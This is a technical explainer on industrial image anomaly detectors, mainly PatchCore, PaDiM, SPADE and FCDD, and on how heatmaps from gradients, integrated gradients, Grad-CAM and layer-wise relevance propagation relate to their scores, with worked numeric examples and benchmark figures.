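A simpler random sample of the bank would consist mostly of common appearances. If 1 good nut in 50 has a slightly darker rim, random sampling might keep very few features of dark rims, and good nuts with such rims would get high scores. The greedy method picks those features early because they lie far from the rest. In Roth and colleagues' tests, reducing the bank to 1% lowered the image-level AUROC only from 0.991 to 0.990 and cut the time per image from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds. Test patches used less than 30% of the features in the full bank and nearly 95% of those in the reduced one.

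### A worked example

Real patch features have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Here each has only two, and the bank holds three features. A = (0, 0) and B = (1, 0) represent ordinary metal, and C = (4, 0) represents a rare but normal appearance, such as a dark rim. A photograph of a scratched nut gives a 2 by 2 grid of patch features:

| Patch | Feature | Nearest stored feature | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
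| Top left | (0, 0.1) | A | 0.1 |
| Top right | (1, 0.2) | B | 0.2 |
| Bottom left | (0.3, 0.4) | A | 0.5 |
| Bottom right (scratch) | (1, 2) | B | 2.0 |

The distances are the map, and the largest, 2.0, is the raw score, $s^*$. PatchCore then multiplies it by a weight that depends on the surroundings of the nearest stored feature. Write $p^*$ for the patch feature with the largest distance, $m^*$ for the stored feature nearest to it and $\mathcal{N}_b(m^*)$ for the $b$ stored features nearest to $m^*$. The final score is

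$$s=\left(1-\frac{\exp\lVert p^*-m^*\rVert_2}{\sum_{m\in\mathcal{N}_b(m^*)}\exp\lVert p^*-m\rVert_2}\right)s^* .$$

With $b=3$ and $m^*$ counted among its own neighbours, the sum covers the whole bank. The scratch lies 2.0 from B, 2.24 from A and 3.61 from C, so the weight is $1-7.39/(7.39+9.36+36.80)\approx0.86$ and the score is about 1.72.

Suppose a second nut has the same map, but its worst patch is at (4, 2). The nearest stored feature is C, again 2.0 away, while B is 3.61 away and A is 4.47 away. The weight rises to 0.94 and the score to 1.89. The two nuts have identical maps but different scores because the second nut's worst patch is closest to a rare kind of normal appearance.

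The weight is always below 1, so it lowers every score, but it lowers the score less in such cases. Roth and colleagues describe this as increasing the score, and they found the reweighted score more robust than the maximum alone. The weight can't fall below $1-1/b$, so with nine neighbours, reweighting can reverse the order of two images only if their raw scores are within about an eighth of each other. The score therefore comes from a single cell of the map and a weight that the map doesn't show.

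PatchCore produces the overlay by enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells, and then smoothing it with a Gaussian. The Gaussian's standard deviation is 4 pixels, a width that Roth and colleagues did not tune. Smoothing changes the overlay but not the score. Each cell covers 8 pixels, so a single high cell surrounded by zeros keeps only about 37% of its height after interpolation and smoothing. A tiny, severe defect that determines the score can therefore look fainter in the overlay than a larger, milder one.

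### Not every PatchCore is the same

Not all software called PatchCore follows these steps. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) uses the average distance to the nine nearest stored features as each patch's local score, then takes the maximum without reweighting it. Averaging makes the result less sensitive to one unrepresentative stored feature, but it also raises the scores of rare normal patches. In the example above, averaging over three neighbours instead of nine would give a patch that matches C exactly a distance of 2.33 instead of 0, almost as much as the scratch's 2.61. The effect is weaker in a real bank, which is much larger, but some banks are still fairly small, such as the paper's toothbrush bank, which has 470 features.

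Their version averages an image-level AUROC of 0.934 on MVTec AD. They compare this with PatchCore's best published result, 0.996, which they note needs an ensemble of three networks and larger images. The ensemble and image size can't explain most of the gap, because Roth and colleagues got 0.990 with a single network of the same type, images of the same size and a bank of the same relative size. The averaging, the missing reweighting or the different split of the test images could each account for part of the gap. Readers of a map labelled "PatchCore" therefore need to know which version made it.

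Because the bank is an explicit list of normal features, an operator can respond to a good product being flagged by adding its patch features to the bank, without retraining the detector. The same study also simulated such corrections using the dataset's labels. Starting from ten good photographs per category, they closed a median of 66% of the gap to a bank built from all the training photographs. Real operators make mistakes, so they might achieve less.

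### Original results on MVTec AD

The table gives the averages over the 15 categories that Roth and colleagues report. The figures for SPADE and PaDiM come from earlier publications.

| Detector | Image-level AUROC | Pixel-level AUROC | AU-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | 0.855 | 0.960 | 0.917 |
| PaDiM | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.921 |
| PatchCore, 25% of the bank | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.934 |
| PatchCore, 1% of the bank | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.931 |

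PatchCore is much better than PaDiM at ranking images and only slightly better at locating defects. SPADE's maps are nearly as good as PaDiM's, but SPADE ranks images much worse because it computes its image score separately, from features of the whole image. Defard and colleagues report an image-level AUROC of 0.979 for PaDiM with a different pretrained network, EfficientNet-B5, but Roth and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

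The difference is larger with few good photographs. With ten per category, PatchCore reached an image-level AUROC of 0.938 and PaDiM 0.832. PaDiM gets only one feature vector per photograph at each position, so it has to estimate a whole covariance matrix from ten vectors. PatchCore can use all 784 features of each photograph at every position.

Roth and colleagues also examined PatchCore's remaining errors. With the cut-off that best balanced missed defects against false alarms on the test set, PatchCore misclassified 42 of the 1,725 test images, flagging 19 good products and missing 23 defective ones. Many of the false alarms came from debatable labels or unusual but normal products. In many of the misses, the map marked the defect, but its values there were too low for the image to pass the cut-off. In one miss, cropping had removed the defect before the image reached the network.

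### Where patch distances stand in 2025 and 2026

PatchCore remains a common baseline and is still close to the best detectors on MVTec AD. *ProCon* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists image-level AUROCs for detectors that handle one category at a time. On MVTec AD, PatchCore has 0.991, while Dinomaly and INP-Former, two recent detectors that learn to reconstruct features, both have 0.997. The gap is wider on two other collections of industrial photographs. PatchCore has 0.951 against Dinomaly's 0.989 on VisA, and 0.894 against INP-Former's 0.921 on Real-IAD. Both newer detectors use features from DINOv2, a transformer trained on photographs without labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from better features and how much from the design.

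PatchCore and INP-Former differ more in their maps than in their scores. On MVTec AD, PatchCore's pixel-level average precision is 0.561 and INP-Former's is 0.702. Average precision depends more than AUROC does on what share of the marked pixels are defective, which matters when defects cover so few pixels.

MVTec AD 2 is much harder. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading detectors had an average AU-PRO below 0.60 on it. The dataset includes transparent and overlapping objects, products that vary a lot even without defects, and tiny defects. Its owners keep the masks for part of the test set on a server, so developers can't tune their detectors to them.

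Liang and Osorio Rivera compare PatchCore's published results on these hidden images with their own results for INP-Former, using AU-PRO calculated up to the point where 5% of normal pixels are wrongly flagged. PatchCore scored 0.288 with images 256 pixels wide and 0.419 with images 512 pixels wide. INP-Former scored 0.345 with its default settings at 392 pixels. Because the image sizes and training settings differ, it is hard to say which design is better. PatchCore's score depends heavily on resolution, as one would expect if some defects are tiny.

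PatchCore was also fairly stable when the hidden images included changes in lighting. At 256 pixels, its score fell from 0.288 to 0.260, while the score of EfficientAD, a fast student–teacher detector, fell from 0.308 to 0.192. PatchCore is more sensitive to some other changes, and can lose accuracy when the software resizes images differently.

### The same design with transformer features

A vision transformer divides a photograph into small squares and outputs one vector for each, so these vectors can serve as patch features. *AnomalyDINO (2024)* stores DINOv2 patch features from a few good photographs and scores each new patch by its distance to the nearest stored feature. Its image score is the average of the highest 1% of these distances rather than the single largest, so one odd patch has less influence.

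Chae and colleagues' own detector, ProCon, changes how the distance is measured. They argue that a defective patch can resemble one stored feature and so get a low score, even though it doesn't fit with the normal features around that one. ProCon therefore blends the five nearest stored features into one vector, giving closer ones more weight, and measures the patch's distance from it. It does this with several memory banks and four layers of DINOv2, then combines the results into one map. The image score is the average of the highest 0.5% of that map. ProCon reached an image-level AUROC of 0.998 on MVTec AD and 0.932 on Real-IAD without training any network.

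Others have combined ideas from PaDiM and PatchCore. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* uses the covariance of normal patch features to rescale them, as PaDiM's distance does, and then stores them in a memory bank. In *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, Weatherly and Lin (2026) bring back the use of patch position. Their detector, DINOSaur, keeps a separate coreset for each grid position and searches only the positions near the patch in question. They tested it on products and conditions that a detector has to learn one after another. It beat every other detector they tried except when the images became progressively rotated, shifted and warped, a test in which all the detectors, including DINOSaur, fell to chance.

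DINOSaur takes the maximum of its patch scores as the image score, as PaDiM does. Across Weatherly and Lin's experiments, excluding the geometric one, image-level and pixel-level AUROC had a correlation of 0.945. They expected this because both come from the same patch scores. The two don't always agree, though, since INP-Former had fairly good maps but poor image scores on MVTec AD 2.

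## How is a heatmap computed for a detector that does not output one?

To get a heatmap from a detector such as Deep SVDD, a developer has to work backwards from its anomaly score. Most attribution methods were designed for image classifiers, but they also work for anomaly detectors if they start from the anomaly score instead of the score for a class such as "horse".

Different methods can give very different heatmaps for the same score, as a detector small enough to work through by hand shows. Suppose that images have only two pixels and that the detector has seen two normal images, (0, 1) and (3, 5). Its score for a new image $x$ is a softened minimum of the squared distances to the normal images $x_j$:

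$$o(x)=-\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\sum_j\exp\left(-\gamma\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2\right).$$

The stiffness $\gamma$ controls how closely this follows the true minimum. The image (3, 1) has squared distances of 9 and 16. With $\gamma=0.5$, its score is 8.94, just under the minimum of 9.

Each pixel value in (3, 1) also occurs in a normal image, but only the combination is unusual. Lowering the first pixel from 3 to 0 would make the image normal, and so would raising the second from 1 to 5. The anomaly could therefore be attributed to either pixel, and each method attributes it differently.

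### Gradients

The simplest heatmap uses the gradient of the score, which measures how fast the score changes when one pixel changes slightly. For the image (3, 1), the gradient is 5.82 for the first pixel and −0.23 for the second. Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.058. In a deep network, one backward pass computes the gradient for every pixel. The heatmap usually shows the absolute values or squares of these gradients.

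Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, object that a gradient explains how the score varies, not why it is high. The distance to a single normal image has a gradient of length 1 whether the new image is slightly or extremely abnormal. Between normal images, the gradient can be zero. In the two-pixel example, the image (1.5, 3) lies exactly halfway between the two normal ones and has a score of 4.86, but the gradient is zero for both pixels, so its heatmap would be blank.

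Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value takes into account the pixel's brightness as well as the score's sensitivity to it. For (3, 1), this gives 17.47 and −0.23, which add up to almost twice the score. The result also depends on where the brightness scale starts. Suppose we subtract 3 from the first pixel of every image, including the normal ones. All the distances stay the same, and so do the score and the gradient. But the first pixel is now 0, so its share drops from 17.47 to 0. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Kindermans and colleagues that found this kind of failure in several heatmap methods. The heatmaps changed when the input was shifted by a constant in a way that left the network's output unchanged.

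### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients compare the image with a baseline, an image that stands for the absence of any feature, such as an all-black picture. The method moves from the baseline $\tilde{x}$ to the image $x$ in a straight line and averages the gradient along the way. Pixel $i$ then gets

$$R_i=(x_i-\tilde{x}_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial o}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}+t(x-\tilde{x})}\,dt .$$

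These shares add up to the image's score minus the baseline's score. They also depend only on the function the network computes, so two networks that give the same output for every input get the same heatmap.

The choice of baseline can determine which pixels the heatmap highlights, though. In the two-pixel example, either normal image would be a sensible baseline, and both have a score of almost zero. With (0, 1) as the baseline, only the first pixel differs, so it gets the whole 8.94 and the second gets nothing. With (3, 5), the second pixel gets the whole 8.94. Both heatmaps satisfy the formula exactly.

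Any pixel that equals its baseline gets a share of zero. With a black baseline, a completely black hole in a metal nut would therefore stay unmarked however much it raised the score.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the score with respect to the output of the network's last convolutional layer, not the pixels. That output is a stack of grids, called channels, and each channel responds to its own kind of pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each channel's grid to get a weight for that channel. At every position it then multiplies each channel's value by its weight, adds up the results and replaces negative totals with zero. If two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.2 and their values at some position are 2 and 1, that position gets 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

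The heatmap is coarse because the last grid of a standard ResNet has one cell for every 32 by 32 pixels, so a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels yields only 8 by 8 cells. The values also don't add up to the score, partly because of the averaging and partly because the method drops negative values.

Some detectors output a density or another score that is higher for more normal images. Running Grad-CAM on that score without reversing its sign would highlight the regions that make the nut look normal.

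### One-class detectors that have used them

In *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-Class Classification*, Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020) build a detector in two stages. They first train a network on normal images with a task that needs no labels, such as recognising how far an image has been rotated. They then apply a simple one-class method to the network's output vectors, such as kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every normal example and adds the bumps up. The density is a smooth function of the vector, and the vector is a smooth enough function of the pixels, so a backward pass can compute how the density changes with each pixel.

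They computed integrated gradients and Grad-CAM for detectors trained on photographs of cats or dogs, with the other animal as the anomaly, and on faces, with eyeglasses as the anomaly. For their best detector, the heatmaps highlighted dogs' faces and the glasses. For an older detector that uses the rotation classifier's confidence as its score, the heatmaps sometimes highlighted things like a person's face in the background. The two detectors had similar image-level AUROC on cats and dogs, at 0.896 and 0.861. Because the evidence is example pictures judged by eye, it shows that the heatmaps are plausible for one detector, but not whether they are faithful.

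In *CutPaste*, Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021) train a network to distinguish good products from copies in which they have cut out a patch and pasted it somewhere else. They then fit a Gaussian to the network's output vectors for good products and score an image by the distance of its output vector from the centre, measured as in PaDiM. On MVTec AD, the detector reaches an image-level AUROC of 0.952. Because the network processes the whole photograph at once, they use Grad-CAM to locate the defects. The heatmaps look good but have a pixel-level AUROC of only 0.883.

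A second version of the detector, trained on patches 64 pixels wide, scores overlapping patches across each photograph to produce a built-in anomaly map, which reached a pixel-level AUROC of 0.960. The gap between this score and the Grad-CAM score does not show that Grad-CAM is inaccurate, because the two maps come from separately trained networks. The whole-image detector may rely partly on regions outside the defect, and a faithful heatmap would then disagree with the masks.

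### Three layers: features, distances and pooling

Layer-wise relevance propagation takes more preparation, because it needs a neural network and some anomaly detectors are not neural networks. In their paper on the Clever Hans effect, Kauffmann and colleagues solve this by writing three kinds of detector as neural networks with a common structure. An optional first layer extracts features from the image, the next layer computes squared distances to one or more templates, and an optional final layer pools the distances into one score.

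| Detector | Features | Templates | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | none, uses pixels | every normal training image | soft minimum |
| Autoencoder | none, uses pixels | its own reconstruction of the image | none |
| Deep one-class | output of a deep network | a fixed centre | none |

The autoencoder and the deep one-class detector already fit this form, but kernel density estimation needs some algebra. With $n$ normal images, the density is

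$$f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\left(-\gamma\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2\right).$$

Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by $\gamma$ gives the soft minimum from the two-pixel example plus a constant, $\log(n)/\gamma$, that doesn't depend on the image, so the rewritten detector ranks images in the same order.

A minimum is appropriate because an image is normal if it resembles any one of the normal examples, and an outlier only if it resembles none of them (Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon, 2018). The distance to the nearest example captures this. The 2018 paper applied this to one-class support vector machines, which keep a weighted subset of the normal examples, and the later paper extended it to autoencoders and deep networks.

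### Passing the score back

Each layer receives a quantity called relevance from the layer above and needs a rule for dividing it among its inputs. At the top, relevance equals the anomaly score. Kauffmann and colleagues derive each rule from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point. They use a point where the layer's output is zero, so the terms of the expansion account for the whole output.

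**Pooling.** For the soft minimum, the reference point comes from subtracting the score from every distance. In the example, the distances 9 and 16 become 0.06 and 7.06, and their soft minimum is exactly zero. The expansion then gives template $j$ a share of

$$R_j=\frac{\exp(-\gamma h_j)}{\sum_{k}\exp(-\gamma h_k)}\;o(x),$$

where $h_j$ is the squared distance to that template. With $\gamma=0.5$, the fractions are 0.971 for the normal image (0, 1) and 0.029 for (3, 5). The first therefore gets 8.68 of the 8.94 points and the second gets 0.26.

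With the soft minimum, the templates' shares shift gradually as a pixel changes. Giving everything to the nearest template would be simpler, but a tiny change to a pixel could then make a different template the nearest and change the whole heatmap.

**Distances.** A squared distance is a sum over pixels, $h_j=\sum_i(x_i-x_{ji})^2$, and it is zero when the image equals the template. The slope there is also zero, so the rule uses the second-order terms of the expansion, which are the squared differences themselves. Each template's share is divided among the pixels in proportion to them:

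$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{(x_i-x_{ji})^2}{h_j}\,R_j .$$

The image (3, 1) differs from (0, 1) only in the first pixel, so the first pixel gets all 8.68. The image differs from (3, 5) only in the second pixel, which gets 0.26. The heatmap is (8.68, 0.26), and its values add up to the score.

The rule attributes the anomaly to the first pixel because (0, 1) is the closer of the two normal images. The detector's own templates serve as the baseline, so no one has to pick one. Adding a constant to a pixel in every image doesn't change the heatmap, because the formula uses only differences. Lowering the stiffness, however, would give the second pixel a larger fraction of the score.

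For a deep one-class detector, relevance has to pass back through more steps. The detector that Kauffmann and colleagues tested on MVTec AD takes 4,096 features from the pretrained network VGG-16, then applies a linear layer that evens out how much the features vary among normal images (whitening). The score is the sum of the squared whitened features, so each whitened feature's starting relevance is its own square.

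Suppose a whitened feature equals −2 because one input contributed +1 and another −3. Its relevance is 4. The rule divides this in proportion to the contributions, which gives the first input 1/(−2) × 4 = −2 and the second −3/(−2) × 4 = 6. The first input gets negative relevance because it moved the feature towards zero and so lowered the score.

The remaining layers consist of units that add up weighted inputs and output zero if the total is negative. If $a_j$ is the value of input $j$, $w_{jk}$ its weight in unit $k$ and $w_{jk}^+$ that weight with negative values replaced by zero, the rule is

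$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_j(w_{jk}+g\,w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{i}a_i(w_{ik}+g\,w_{ik}^+)}\,R_k .$$

The number $g$ is zero or more, and higher values give more weight to the inputs that raised the unit's activation. Kauffmann and colleagues note that larger values tend to make the heatmaps more stable in strongly nonlinear networks, but the detector does not determine which value is right.

The procedure takes one backward pass and does not need the distribution of the training images. Kauffmann and colleagues used it to show that all three kinds of detector sometimes rely on the wrong features.

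### For an autoencoder, the heatmap is the error map

An autoencoder has no feature layer and no pooling in this scheme, and its only template is the reconstruction $r(x)$. The distance rule then gives each pixel

$$R_i=(r_i(x)-x_i)^2,$$

which is exactly the squared reconstruction error. The heatmap from LRP is therefore the same picture as the built-in anomaly map.

The agreement depends on treating the reconstruction as a constant, when it actually changes with the image. For example, an autoencoder that replaces each of three pixels with their average rebuilds the image (3, 0, 0) as (1, 1, 1). The squared errors are 4, 1 and 1, so the score is 6, and the map gives the first pixel two-thirds of it. But setting that pixel to 0 would make the reconstruction perfect and reduce the score to zero. The other two pixels get relevance only because the first one made their reconstruction wrong.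 Applying LRP through the encoder and decoder as well would need further rules and would generally give a different heatmap.

### How much depends on the rule

The formula with $g$ is only one way to pass relevance through a unit. *Playing the Network Backward* describes the alternatives, and an example with one unit shows how much they can differ. Suppose the unit's two inputs contribute +3 and −1, so it outputs 2, and its relevance is also 2.

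| Rule | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| $g=0$ | 3 | −1 |
| $g=1$ | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Positive contributions only | 2 | 0 |
| Positive contributions doubled, negative ones subtracted once | 4 | −2 |

Every row adds up to 2, so keeping the total constant doesn't determine a single heatmap. Such differences can build up over a network's many layers.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tries to unify these methods by treating the backward pass as a game between two players, in which the positive and negative weights determine whose turn it is. Gradients and the rules in the last two rows then become different settings of one framework. The paper also notes that the total does not stay constant in vision transformers, because their attention weights depend on the image. Developers usually work around this by treating the attention weights as fixed, much as Kauffmann and colleagues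 treat the autoencoder's reconstruction.

LRP also depends on how someone writes the detector as a network, a step that Ruff and colleagues call "neuralization" in their review. They note that a detector can have several exactly equivalent networks, which may lead to different heatmaps. They therefore look for a single structure that fits many detectors, so that differences between heatmaps are more likely to reflect differences between detectors. Integrated gradients avoid this problem but need a baseline, which is also a choice made outside the detector.

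Testing the detector itself can show whether those choices work well. In 2018, Kauffmann and colleagues trained a one-class support vector machine on small patches of CIFAR-10 photographs and compared several heatmaps of its scores. Because blanking out highlighted pixels can make an image more abnormal, they removed each pixel's differences from the normal examples, starting with the most highlighted pixel. The score fell fastest when they followed their own heatmap. It fell more slowly with the gradient, and an edge detector did poorly. The test probably favours their method, since it removes the same differences the method uses to build its heatmap.

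### The weight-randomisation check

A heatmap might look convincing and have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple test for this. They replace a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers and compute the heatmap again. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network learned, so a heatmap that stays the same can't depend on it. Usually they start with the top layer and work down, comparing heatmaps at each stage.

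When the model's weights were randomized, the heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, and from its combination with Grad-CAM hardly changed even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model, so they could not show an engineer what in the detector caused a false alarm.

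Heatmaps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of the bird in a photograph after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers. The signs of the heatmap values, however, were scrambled almost at once. Whether the two methods pass this test therefore depends on whether one compares signed or absolute values, and overlays often show absolute values.

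Adebayo and colleagues also retrained classifiers on randomly shuffled labels and found that some heatmaps still traced the object. That check has no direct counterpart for a detector trained only on good products, since all its training images have the same label.

### Replies to the check

Most replies to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* concern what a failure means. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the images and the task. If a photograph contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so their heatmaps look alike for a reason unrelated to the method. The paper uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation pass this version of the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*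 (2021) found that heatmaps from methods that leave gradients unmodified do change when the weights are randomised, but that the outcome also depends on how the weights are randomised.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed criticism. It compares the randomisation check with an occlusion test, which blurs the 30 most highlighted regions of an image one by one and records how far the classifier's output falls. LRP and guided backpropagation did badly on the randomisation check but clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on occlusion. Several of the researchers helped to invent LRP, so they had a stake in the result, but others can verify the two reasons they give for the mismatch.

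One problem is that the check favors noisy heatmaps. It often measures the similarity of two heatmaps with the structural similarity index, which falls when their patterns are uncorrelated. A heatmap of pure static would score close to the best possible result, because two samples of static are uncorrelated. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps them pass.

The other reason is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, the grass can't affect the output whatever the top layers do, so a faithful heatmap should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay influential. Under Binder and colleagues' formula, if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has about a 3% chance of contributing more after the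 weights above are randomised. In a ResNet, whose skip connections carry signals around layers, randomising one late layer barely changed the output or the heatmap.

Binder and colleagues accept that a heatmap should respond when the model changes. They recommend using this check to test whether the heatmap responds at all, not to rank the methods that pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly calls such checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be useless for a given task.

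Newer versions try to make the comparison more informative. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes one from 2024 that averages the results over noisy copies of each image. *Playing the Network Backward* compares the routes that relevance takes through the network as well as the heatmaps. These routes distinguish trained networks from randomised ones even where the heatmaps look similar, so similar heatmaps can come from different calculations.

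The concern remains for LRP, however. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested a new LRP variant on VGG-16 by randomising the last three layers. The heatmaps before and after randomisation had a rank correlation of about 1.00, although their structural similarity fell to around 0.5.

All of these experiments used classifiers, but the check could also be run on an anomaly detector. In Kauffmann and colleagues' deep one-class detector, VGG-16 is pretrained on general photographs, and only the whitening layer on top is fitted to the good products. Randomising that layer would erase everything the detector had learned about good nuts. Some resemblance between the heatmaps before and after would be normal, since the pretrained layers would still respond to the same edges and textures. But if the heatmap didn't change at all, it would show what VGG-16 responds to in any photograph of a nut, not what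 made this nut abnormal.

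## Does a built-in map fully account for the score?

A built-in anomaly map is faithful by construction in one respect, because the detector computes its score from the map and no separate procedure can get the relationship between them wrong. But an inspector who looks at an overlay and blames a scratch for a nut's high score relies on three steps. The network turns pixels into cells, an aggregation rule turns the cells into a score, and the display software turns the cells into colours. One of these steps can be exact while another is inexact.

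### From cells to a score

Suppose a scratched nut has a map of four cells, with local scores of 5.0, 4.8, 1.0 and 0.9, and that clean metal normally scores 0.9. The table gives the nut's overall score under three aggregation rules, before and after resetting one or both of the high-scoring cells to 0.9.

| Rule | Score | First cell reset | Second cell reset | Both reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11.7 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 3.7 |
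| Mean of the two largest | 4.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Maximum | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

FCDD's score is the sum of the map's cells. The first cell contributes 5.0 of the 11.7 points, and resetting it lowers the score by 4.1 whatever the other cells contain. Resetting both bright cells lowers the score by the sum of their separate reductions, 4.1 and 3.9. At this step, FCDD's map therefore accounts for the score completely.

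PaDiM takes the maximum, so the first cell supplies the whole score. Resetting that cell lowers the score only from 5.0 to 4.8, because the second cell then sets the score. Resetting both lowers it by 4.0, twenty times as much. If the factory polished out the first defect, the detector would probably still reject the nut. The overlay shows two almost equally bright patches, and an inspector can't see from it that one set the score and the other would give nearly the same score without it.

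Even when the score is the sum of the map's cells, a cell's share of the score can differ from its share of what makes the nut abnormal. A good nut with 0.9 in every cell would score 3.6, so the scratched nut scores 8.1 above normal. The two bright cells supply 84% of its score but 99% of the 8.1 excess. FCDD keeps this difference small by training clean patches towards zero. The difference would be larger in a detector that summed patch distances, because clean patches rarely match a stored feature exactly.

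Developers use the maximum because most defects are small. *Latent Anomaly Knowledge Excavation* (2026), which builds a detector on a vision-language model, uses the largest patch deviation on the grounds that averaging over the whole image easily suppresses sparse abnormal regions. On a grid of 28 by 28 cells, for instance, a slight change of finish that adds 0.01 to every cell raises the sum by 7.8, about as much as the two scratched cells do in the example.

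The detector in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), like several others, averages the highest 1% of local scores, which is a compromise between using only the highest score and averaging them all. On a 32 by 32 grid, about ten cells set the score, but the overlay displays all 1,024.

PatchCore's reweighting weakens the link between map and score a little further. With nine neighbours, the weight lies between 0.89 and 1. Suppose it is 0.90 for the first cell in the example and 0.96 for the second. The nut's score is then 5.0 × 0.90 = 4.5. If the first cell is reset, the score comes from the second cell and is 4.8 × 0.96 = 4.6, so removing the brightest cell raises the score. The effect is small, but the map alone isn't enough to predict even its direction.

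SPADE, the nearest-neighbour detector that PaDiM and PatchCore improved on, computes its score without using its map. Cohen and Hoshen (2020) describe two separate searches in *Sub-Image Anomaly Detection with Deep Pyramid Correspondences*. For the score, SPADE averages the last grid of a pretrained ResNet into one vector for the whole photograph and takes the mean squared distance to the 50 most similar good photographs. For the map, it compares features from the first three blocks at each position with those of the same 50 photographs.

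SPADE computes its score and its map in separate searches, which share a network and a set of reference images but use different layers. Setting every cell of the map to zero would therefore leave the score unchanged. Cohen and Hoshen intended the map as a second stage, to locate the defect after the score had flagged an image. Roth and colleagues attribute the two-stage design to the computation needed to search the patch features of all defect-free images, which SPADE avoids by first choosing a few that resemble the test image.

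SPADE's overlay looks just like PatchCore's and agrees with the masks nearly as well. It shows where a photograph differs from similar good ones, but not why the score was high. Explaining the score would require an attribution method, as it does for Deep SVDD.

### From pixels to a cell

FCDD's score is the sum of the cells in its map, so the map shows how much each cell contributes. An inspector wants to know which pixels contribute, and the map doesn't fully show this because anything in a cell's receptive field can raise that cell's value.

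Liznerski and colleagues measured how much the size of the receptive field matters. For MVTec AD, they trained six versions of FCDD with the same number of layers but increasingly large convolution filters. The receptive fields ranged from 53 pixels wide to 243 pixels, which is wider than the photograph.

| Receptive field (pixels) | 53 | 91 | 129 | 167 | 205 | 243 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
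| Pixel-level AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The maps also became less concentrated and more "blobby". The score was still the exact sum of the cells in all six versions, so the version with the largest receptive field passes the aggregation test even though its cells can respond to almost anything in the picture.

In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, image-level AUROC fell only from 0.933 to 0.924 as the receptive field grew from 18 pixels to the full 32. A developer who watched only that figure would not notice that the map had become worse at locating anomalies. The comparison is indirect, though, because the two experiments use different images and Liznerski and colleagues give only pixel-level figures for MVTec AD. Those figures also measure agreement with masks. A drop would be expected if cells respond to distant pixels, but it doesn't prove that they do.

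Each cell of PatchCore's map covers 8 by 8 pixels of the overlay but can respond to a much larger area of the photograph. In a WideResNet-50, a cell of the second block has a receptive field about 90 pixels wide and a cell of the third about 270, and averaging over neighbouring cells widens both. A cell in the middle of the map can therefore, in principle, respond to any pixel of a 224-pixel photograph, but the influence usually fades quickly away from the centre, so the effective field is much smaller.

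Smoothing allows for this uncertainty, and the amount of smoothing strongly affects how good a map looks. Liznerski and colleagues varied the width of the Gaussian bump that FCDD uses to enlarge its map. The average pixel-level AUROC on MVTec AD rose from 0.857 at a standard deviation of 4 pixels to 0.903 at 8 pixels, and peaked at 0.922 at 14.

The score comes from the small grid, so the whole gain of 6.5 percentage points came from drawing the same numbers differently. That gain is larger than FCDD's lead over the best earlier methods, which averaged 0.89, so FCDD would have ranked below them with the narrowest bump. A developer with images of only good products couldn't have found the best width, because that requires masks of the defects.

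Smoothing can still be legitimate. If a cell responds to a region 62 pixels wide, a broad bump describes its evidence more accurately than a sharp dot. But we can't tell from the improvement in AUROC whether the bump matches the cell's true sensitivity or is merely about the right size for the defects.

### The same step in prototype classifiers

Researchers have tested the step from grid cells to pixels more thoroughly in prototype classifiers, which classify an image by comparing its parts with examples. The best known, ProtoPNet, turns a photograph of a bird into a grid of vectors and compares each vector with learned prototypes, which come from patches of training photographs. It keeps the highest similarity in the grid for each prototype and scores each class with a weighted sum of these values. Its explanation shows a patch of the new photograph beside the prototype to indicate that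 the two look alike.

ProtoPNet closely resembles PatchCore. Both compare patch vectors with stored ones, keep a single extreme value, and draw their maps by enlarging a small grid. ProtoPNet's problems are the same kind as PatchCore's but probably worse, because it works on the network's last grid, which is coarser and has larger receptive fields than the middle layers PatchCore uses.

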